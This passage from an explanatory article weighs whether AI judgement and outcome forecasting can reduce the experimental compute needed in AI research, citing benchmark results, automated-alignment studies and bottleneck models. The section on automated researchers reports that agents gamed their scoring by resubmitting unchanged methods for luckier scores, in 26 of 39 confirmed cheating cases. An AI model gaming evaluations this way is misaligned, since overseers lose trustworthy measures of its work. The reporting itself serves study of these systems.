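| Forecasts with an R² of 0.13 | 1.29 | 73 | 6 |
| Forecasts with an R² of 0.49 | 1.61 | 91 | 12 |
| Perfect forecasts | 1.77 | 100 | 16 |

The weakest and strongest forecasters that Bansal and colleagues tested had R² values of 0.13 and 0.49. With the stronger one, three runs are about as useful as twelve without a forecaster. Compared with testing all sixteen ideas, the developer saves 520 GPU-hours and gives up about 9 per cent of the possible gain. The calculation assumes that a run measures an idea's true effect. If results vary a lot between random seeds, even testing all sixteen ideas may not identify the best.

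A forecaster can also screen ideas that nobody has the compute to test. If it ranks 1,000 ideas with an R² of 0.49, its top choice will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than the best of the original sixteen. This figure is less trustworthy, because real outcomes may not follow a bell curve so far from the average. A large search is also more likely to find ideas that the forecaster badly overrates, as happened when a model was trained on GPT-6 Sol's forecasts.

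Researchers spend much of their effort on ideas that fail. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed two of its most active contributors. The Decoder reports that the two spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

A forecast cannot replace the final run, because the developer needs the trained model, but final runs may use only a small share of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. If forecasts could replace three-quarters of those experiments, they would free about two-thirds of all research compute.

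### Measuring judgement in GPU-hours

Researchers think of their own experiments rather than just choosing from a fixed list. They then interpret each result and use it to plan the next experiment. *TasteVal* measures how much compute good judgement saves over this whole cycle.

Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result, so the Researcher gains little from being a good programmer. The Researcher has 40 hours of GPU time within a limit of 120 hours overall. It sees its scores on validation data, but its final score comes from hidden test data.

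The tasks are secret, but the paper describes a similar one that it did not use. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The compute multiplier is then

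expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

where both figures are the time taken to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. *TasteVal* averages these ratios over six runs per task and then over the tasks.

The table gives the results for some of the 20 models. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the expert's result.

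| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | – | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level well before surpassing it, and its final results were only 14 per cent better than theirs. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores have taken more than a year to double.

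The experts still accounted better for random variation between runs. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much repeated runs differed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. The researchers found no major component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by models or in the human experts' submissions.

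The tasks are small and tidy compared with research on the largest models. They need only one chip, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The benchmark also gives the Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving. Because the Researcher runs one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments in parallel might save a different amount.

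### More thinking between experiments

A model might save runs by thinking longer before each one. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its low reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The researchers then tried a version that had to keep writing until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

This version used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting, but cost 53 per cent more in total. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping a run early. It also read more of the literature, so even if the gain is real, we can't attribute it to forecasting.

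### How close the forecasts come to the noise floor

*TasteVal* tested forecasting separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The forecaster read a description of each experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and predicted the new validation score. The researchers divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run and capped the result at 2.

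For example, if the scores so far are 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72, the average change is 0.03. If the next score is 0.75, a forecast of 0.735 is off by 0.015, which is half the average change, so its error is 0.5. Repeating the last score, 0.72, would be off by 0.03, an error of 1.

Across all the experiments, predicting a repeat of the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and predicting a repeat of the best score so far gave 0.56. The researchers estimated a noise floor of 0.21 by running 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, which implies an error of roughly 0.41. Measured from the stronger baseline of 0.56, they have closed a little over two-fifths of the gap.

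The true floor is probably higher than 0.21, because the Coder can implement the same description in slightly different ways and the estimate leaves out that variation. If so, the best models are closer to the floor than these figures suggest.

Extending the trend, the researchers expect models to close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They assumed a curve that levels off at the noise floor, so it estimates when models will get near the floor if progress continues, but provides no evidence that they will get there. The test also doesn't show how many runs the forecasts would have saved, because the researchers measured the size of the errors and not the quality of choices based on the forecasts.

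### What automated researchers did in 2026

The best-documented automated research of 2026 relied mainly on running experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system developed at Anthropic that gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a small language model and one fault to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, ranked a few candidate methods, and trained the model with its first choice for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

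The agents produced 1,601 methods. At half an hour of training each, that is about 800 GPU-hours. For each of the ten faults, the top method improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

These are the developers' own results, and the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the winning automated method was the best of about 150. Even if all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the average by chance. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed.

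An agent makes an informal forecast when it ranks its candidates, but the study measures the methods, not the accuracy of those rankings. Trial and error was practical because each trial took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that studying them will require many long runs. For future work, they therefore propose training "research outcome forecasters" to select which interventions to test. Another proposal for future work is a forecaster that could learn from the failures of earlier model generations which rare faults to expect in the next.

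OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the company, again from its own measurements. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown, so coding agents may explain only part of the increase. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

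High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. The account mentions no system that forecasts results in place of experiments. It describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

An episode at OpenAI also hints that a laboratory would reuse most of the compute that forecasts save. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and their allocation of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. A good forecaster would therefore probably change which experiments are run and speed up progress, without reducing the number of runs much.

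### Whether experiments limit AI-driven research

If AI systems take over AI research, their labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would then hold back progress. Some argue that it would, because machine learning is empirical and even a million brilliant researchers would have to wait for results.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has put this argument in economic terms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the formula before arguing against the conclusion:

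Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, and L is research labour, including that of AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is ½ here, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and progress approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). Epoch uses a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and at zero there is none.

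Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research, because the manufacturing data show what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of experiments near that size must have fallen, yet progress did not slow. This last point would be stronger if total compute had stayed constant, since Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute.

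Forethought also mentions a limiting case in which an unlimited number of AI workers simulate the experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic "in their heads". The post uses the example only to show that labour can replace compute in principle, and says it won't be feasible in practice. AI workers run on chips too, so simulating the experiments would only move the work from one set of chips to another.

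Several forecasters expect better judgement to make up for much of the shortage. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, count expensive experiments among the main obstacles to a runaway feedback loop, but find possible ways around them. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that improvements in research judgement alone could accelerate progress. Forethought cites a survey by two of its members, in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

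Even optimists' estimates allow for a bottleneck. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will increase 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that automated research will compress more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

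Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They ask how much a more capable AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one, and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising. They list compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace it was inconclusive. In a short summary, two of the paper's authors add that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible (METR, 2026).

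*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) names the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao among those who say that AI agents contribute to research but find only the easy improvements. The absence of new inventions in *TasteVal* is consistent with this view. If easy improvements run out, good judgement about known methods may save fewer runs than it does now.

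### Putting the multiplier into the forecasts

*TasteVal* shows how much the dispute depends on judgement. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch index. Each point is equivalent to about 15 per cent more experimental compute, an effect that the 9 per cent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues does not include.

If AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers, adding this effect would make progress self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI workers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. In the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that judgement alone produces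 acceleration rises from 51 to 88 per cent with the same trend.

*TasteVal* calls these calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts. No experiment has tested their assumption that a trend measured on single-chip tasks with quick, clear scores also holds for the largest training runs.

Laboratories could directly measure how many training runs a forecaster saves in ordinary research. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. They consider this expensive and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Laboratories could use the same design to compare teams with and without a forecaster.
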